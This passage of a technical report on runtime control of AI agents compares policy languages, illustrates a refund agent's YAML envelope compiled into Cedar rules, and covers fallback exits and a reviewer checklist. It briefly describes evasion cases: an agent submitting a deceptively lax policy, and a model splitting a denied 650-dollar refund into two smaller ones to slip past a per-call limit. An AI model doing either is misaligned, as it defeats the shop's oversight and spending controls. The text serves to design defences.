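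The authorisation server checks the agent's declared lists of actions and locations but does not have to analyse the Rego itself. According to the draft, a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks stricter than it is. Units are poorly specified here too. One sample policy allows purchases up to 50 dollars by comparing an amount with `50.0`, and the currency appears only in a comment.

| Proposal | Conditions of competence | Limits on history | Response on leaving | Enforcement |
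|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal | Subjects only | None | Escalate, at level L2 | Tests before deployment |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | ODD | Listed among the controls | Halt, refuse or escalate | Other software |
| Bensalem and colleagues | ODD | Time before a checkpoint | Restrict the plan, hand over or reach a safe state | Three layers, only sketched |
| Nederveld | None | Running time | For tool errors only | Software that runs the agent |
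| van Bussel | None, though it holds test cases | Call rates | Approval with a time limit | Software that runs the agent |
| Liu and colleagues | None | None | Do less, ask a person or seek new authorisation | Each service the agent calls |

The proposals that describe an agent's competence rely on a separate system for enforcement, and the Internet-Drafts on enforcement contain little about competence. Anyone who needs both has to extend one format or connect two.

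### Extend an ODD format, extend a policy language, or compile

**Extending an ODD format** would give the shop taxonomies, units, and rules that include or exclude conditions. OpenODD also uses the same terms for the design limits, the place of deployment and the current situation. An adaptation of its concept to farm machines showed that authors can add a whole category. But OpenODD describes situations, so the shop would have to invent principals, actions and history limits, and standard tools might not load the result. No gateway reads the format. Readers could also mistake a spending limit inside an ODD for something the shop established by testing. This choice seems best for a company that makes physical machines and has few permissions to express.

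**Extending a policy language** lets reviewers read the same text that the gateway runs. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) extends Cedar by adding annotations to ordinary permit and forbid policies. A proxy between the agent and its tools interprets the annotations, which can remove fields from a response or hold a call until a person decides. Holding a call adds "defer" to Cedar's two decisions, allow and deny. The data owner sets the maximum permission, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it.

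In the main comparison, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through, in 57.6 per cent of runs without the proxy and 0.2 per cent with it. The proxy reduced the share of requests the agents fulfilled from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, but raised the share of runs that were both useful and safe by about 22 percentage points. These results support enforcement outside the model. The trials didn't test human approval, because the released prototype can hold a call but can't resume it.

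Cedar's analysis tools cover the permit and forbid policies but not what the annotations do. A policy file also has no natural place for a condition that the gateway can't check. For a small set of rules, an annotation such as `@basis("tested in English only")` may be enough to stop a shop manager from deleting a limit of competence by mistake.

**Compiling an envelope into policy** means keeping both kinds of condition in a declarative file and generating rules from the enforceable part. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) provides a precedent with its policy language for agents, which a compiler translates into Rego. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests deriving policy templates from an "agent card", a structured description of an agent's authority, written before deployment. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise separates the declaration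 of permitted behaviour from the software that enforces it.

The envelope and the deployed policy can stop matching. Suppose an engineer clears a backlog by raising the refund limit to 800 dollars directly at the gateway. The envelope still gives 500, so an auditor who reads it gets the wrong limit, and the next compilation silently undoes the change. The shop can prevent this by letting only its build system edit the gateway's policies. It can also recompile the envelope every night and compare the result with the deployed policy. Cedar Analysis can do the comparison for ordinary Cedar. Conditions on history have to be compared as text, which works if the compiler always produces the same output from the same file.

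The compiler is also one more program that can contain mistakes. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends scaling a specification to the risk, and that seems right here. An organization that only needs permissions should just write them in Cedar. If an agent was tested under conditions that the gateway can't detect, as the refund agent was, a compiled envelope is probably worth the extra work.

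### The refund agent's envelope

The YAML below is an illustration, and no existing tool reads it. Amounts are in whole cents, and their attribute names include the unit.

```yaml
# Illustration only
envelope: refund-agent
version: 1.4.0
void_if_changed: [model, refund_tool, language_detector]

vocabulary:
  employee:         {type: id, source: login_token}
  amount_usd_cents: {type: integer, unit: US cent, min: 1, source: tool_call}
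  order_currency:   {type: enum, values: [USD, EUR, JPY], source: order_database}
  language:         {type: enum, values: [en, other, unknown], source: language_detector}

tested_conditions:
  english_only:
    require: language == en
    evidence: test-report-2026-10
    enforced_by: message_filter
    on_exit: hand_over

permissions:
  employee_john:
    require: employee == John
    enforced_by: gateway
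    on_exit: refuse
  dollars_only:
    require: order_currency == USD
    enforced_by: gateway
    on_exit: hand_over
  order_limit:
    require: amount_usd_cents <= 50000
    enforced_by: gateway
    on_exit: ask_approval

history_limits:
  daily_total:
    sum: amount_usd_cents
    events: authorised refunds, including the current one
    window: 24h, rolling
    shared_by: all employees and customers
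    reset: none
    max: 200000
    enforced_by: gateway
    on_exit: pause

exits:
  ask_approval: {from: supervisor, within: 1h, then: hand_over}
  pause:        {at_most: 24h, then: hand_over}
  hand_over:    {to: support_team, include: [conversation, completed_steps]}
exit_order: [refuse, hand_over, pause, ask_approval]
```

Only the tested condition, `english_only`, has an `evidence` field. A manager who wants to delete the condition will find a test report in that field, which suggests testing the agent in another language before relaxing the limit. A fuller version would also name the person who approved each permission.

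The `source` field shows a reviewer which values the model can change, in this case only the amount.

The `void_if_changed` line exists because evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about their probabilities, which engineers have to re-estimate when somebody replaces the model. The gateway can't enforce this line, so the shop's deployment software has to compare the installed versions with the tested ones and stop the launch if they differ.

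The refund agent doesn't need delegation limits or obligations, so both are missing. An agent that can start other agents needs limits on how many it starts, what permissions they have and how far they can delegate in turn, as *Agent-Native Applications* proposes. An agent with duties, such as notifying a customer after a refund, needs the obligations that *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* adds to permissions.

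### One entry that compiles and one that doesn't

On AgentCore, the entry `order_limit` would become a Dogwood rule:

```
@id("order_limit")
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount_usd_cents > 50000 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Staff__approve"::response{
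    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.amount_usd_cents: context.input.amount_usd_cents,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The `when` clause is the negation of `require`. The `unless temporal` clause comes from `ask_approval`, and its one-hour window comes from the entry under `exits`. The approval has to match the amount as well as the order, because otherwise a supervisor's approval of a 650-dollar refund would also allow a refund of 6,500 dollars. The rule doesn't need to test for a missing amount as long as the refund tool makes that argument mandatory. The compiler would also use the `min` in the vocabulary to write another `forbid` for amounts below one cent, and it would write a `permit` for John with no limit on the amount.

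The entry `english_only` can't compile for this gateway, because a refund call doesn't include the language. The compiler should list the entry as enforced by the message filter, and stop with an error if `enforced_by` is empty. It shouldn't skip the entry silently, because the envelope would then list a check that nothing performs.

### Why leaving the envelope needs its own field

A vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD, and an agent similarly needs a fallback for when a policy engine denies a call. The engine does nothing after the denial, but the agent still has a customer waiting and possibly a half-completed task. Unless someone has specified what happens next, it will depend on the language model's output.

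If the model is left to decide what to do after a 650-dollar refund is denied, it could try to finish the task by requesting two refunds of 325 dollars on the same order. Both would pass, because the compiled rule checks each call and not the total for the order. The shop should close this gap regardless. The simplest way is to have the refund tool add up all refunds on an order and reject any that would take the total over the limit without approval. But the model would have less reason to look for a way around the rule if the response to the denial were "wait for a supervisor".

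Liu and colleagues let the agent choose among asking for a wider policy, asking a person, and doing something that needs less permission. They prefer the last option for small violations. For a refund, that would mean paying 500 of the 650 dollars the customer is owed, so the shop should make this choice in advance.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act inside its envelope, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain outside it. However, its basic definition of an envelope is a set of allowed actions, which an action is either in or not, so somebody still has to define which actions count as "at the boundary". Giving each condition its own exit avoids this problem. For example, exceeding the refund limit leads to a request for approval, and a Spanish message leads to a handover.

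| | Pause | Ask for approval | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finishes the task | The agent | The agent | A person |
| What ends the wait | The condition holds again | A person decides | A person takes the case |
| Refund agent's example | The daily total is full | A refund of 650 dollars | A message in Spanish |
| What the shop must store | The pending request | The exact request that the person saw | The conversation and the completed steps |
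| Main danger | The facts change in the meantime | The approver agrees by reflex | Nobody takes the case |

Pausing takes the least effort of the possible responses because nobody has to intervene. If the agent has refunded 1,800 dollars and a customer is owed 450, the agent can wait until enough earlier refunds drop out of the 24-hour window. It must then check every condition again, since a colleague may have paid the customer meanwhile. AAIF has a file for saving a paused agent, but the software that restores it may repeat tool calls that were still in progress. A repeated payment call could pay the customer twice unless the payment service recognises duplicates.

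Approval lets the agent continue sooner, but it takes a person's attention. Millstone and colleagues say that a safe version must show the approver a complete copy of the request and apply the approval only to that copy. The proxy must deny the call if no decision arrives before the deadline, and it must be unable to send an approved call twice. Their prototype stores only part of the request, and the full mechanism exists only in their company's production system.

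People also tend to stop reading what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long approvers take and how often they change or reject a request. If they accept everything almost immediately, the draft treats the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. It also suggests mixing in harmless but incorrect requests, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers catch. A shop could include a few refund requests with wrong amounts each month.

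Handing over is the only one of the three that works when the agent isn't competent, and it is the closest to what a vehicle does, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. The measures in the same draft cover how soon a person acknowledges the case, how soon that person is actually in control, what information arrives, and what the agent does in between. If the refund agent has already paid a customer but not sent the return label, the person taking over needs to know both.

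One request can fail several conditions. A Spanish-speaking customer who is owed 650 dollars triggers both `ask_approval` and `hand_over`. Approval alone would send the case back to an agent that can't read it, so the `exit_order` line gives the handover priority. At the gateway, the application can look up the exits of the `forbid` policies named in Cedar's response and choose the one that comes first in `exit_order`. The message filter, which checks the language, has to follow the same order.

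### The three languages and a reviewer's checklist

The table compares the languages on the five criteria from the refund example. Tool support also depends on who maintains a language. Cedar began at AWS, but according to InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026), it now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Open Policy Agent. Cedar is at the foundation's entry level, called "Sandbox".

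| Criterion | OpenODD | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed attributes | Yes, with fixed lists and quantities | Yes, in a schema, but without numeric ranges | Optional, through JSON Schema |
| Units | Yes, but none for money | Durations only | Functions that read a few suffixes |
| Logical operators | AND, OR, and sections that include or exclude | AND, OR, NOT and if-then-else, and a forbid always wins | AND, OR, NOT and "every", with precedence up to the author |
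| Verifiability | Software can check situations and contradictions, in a closely related format | A solver can compare any two valid policy sets | Test cases, with no general comparison |
| Tool support | A commercial editor, but no gateway | Validator, analyser and gateways | Formatter, test runner and gateways |

A reviewer with an envelope and its policies in hand can work through these questions:

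1. Does every attribute have a type, a sensible range and, if it is a quantity, a unit?
2. Does each condition rest on test evidence or on somebody's decision, and does the file name the report or the person?
3. Where does each value come from, and can the model change it?
4. What happens if the value is missing? Send a request without it and see.
5. Which component enforces each entry? Look first for entries that name none.
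6. Do the limits hold if the agent splits a request in two, repeats it, or sends ten at once?
7. Does each history limit state its events, its window, whose calls share the total, and what resets it?
8. Does the deployed policy allow everything the envelope allows, and nothing more? Include the exact boundary values in the tests.
9. What does the agent do when it leaves the envelope, who receives the case, and what happens if that person doesn't respond?
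10. Which changes to the model, the tools or the detectors void the file, and what stops the agent from running on an old one?
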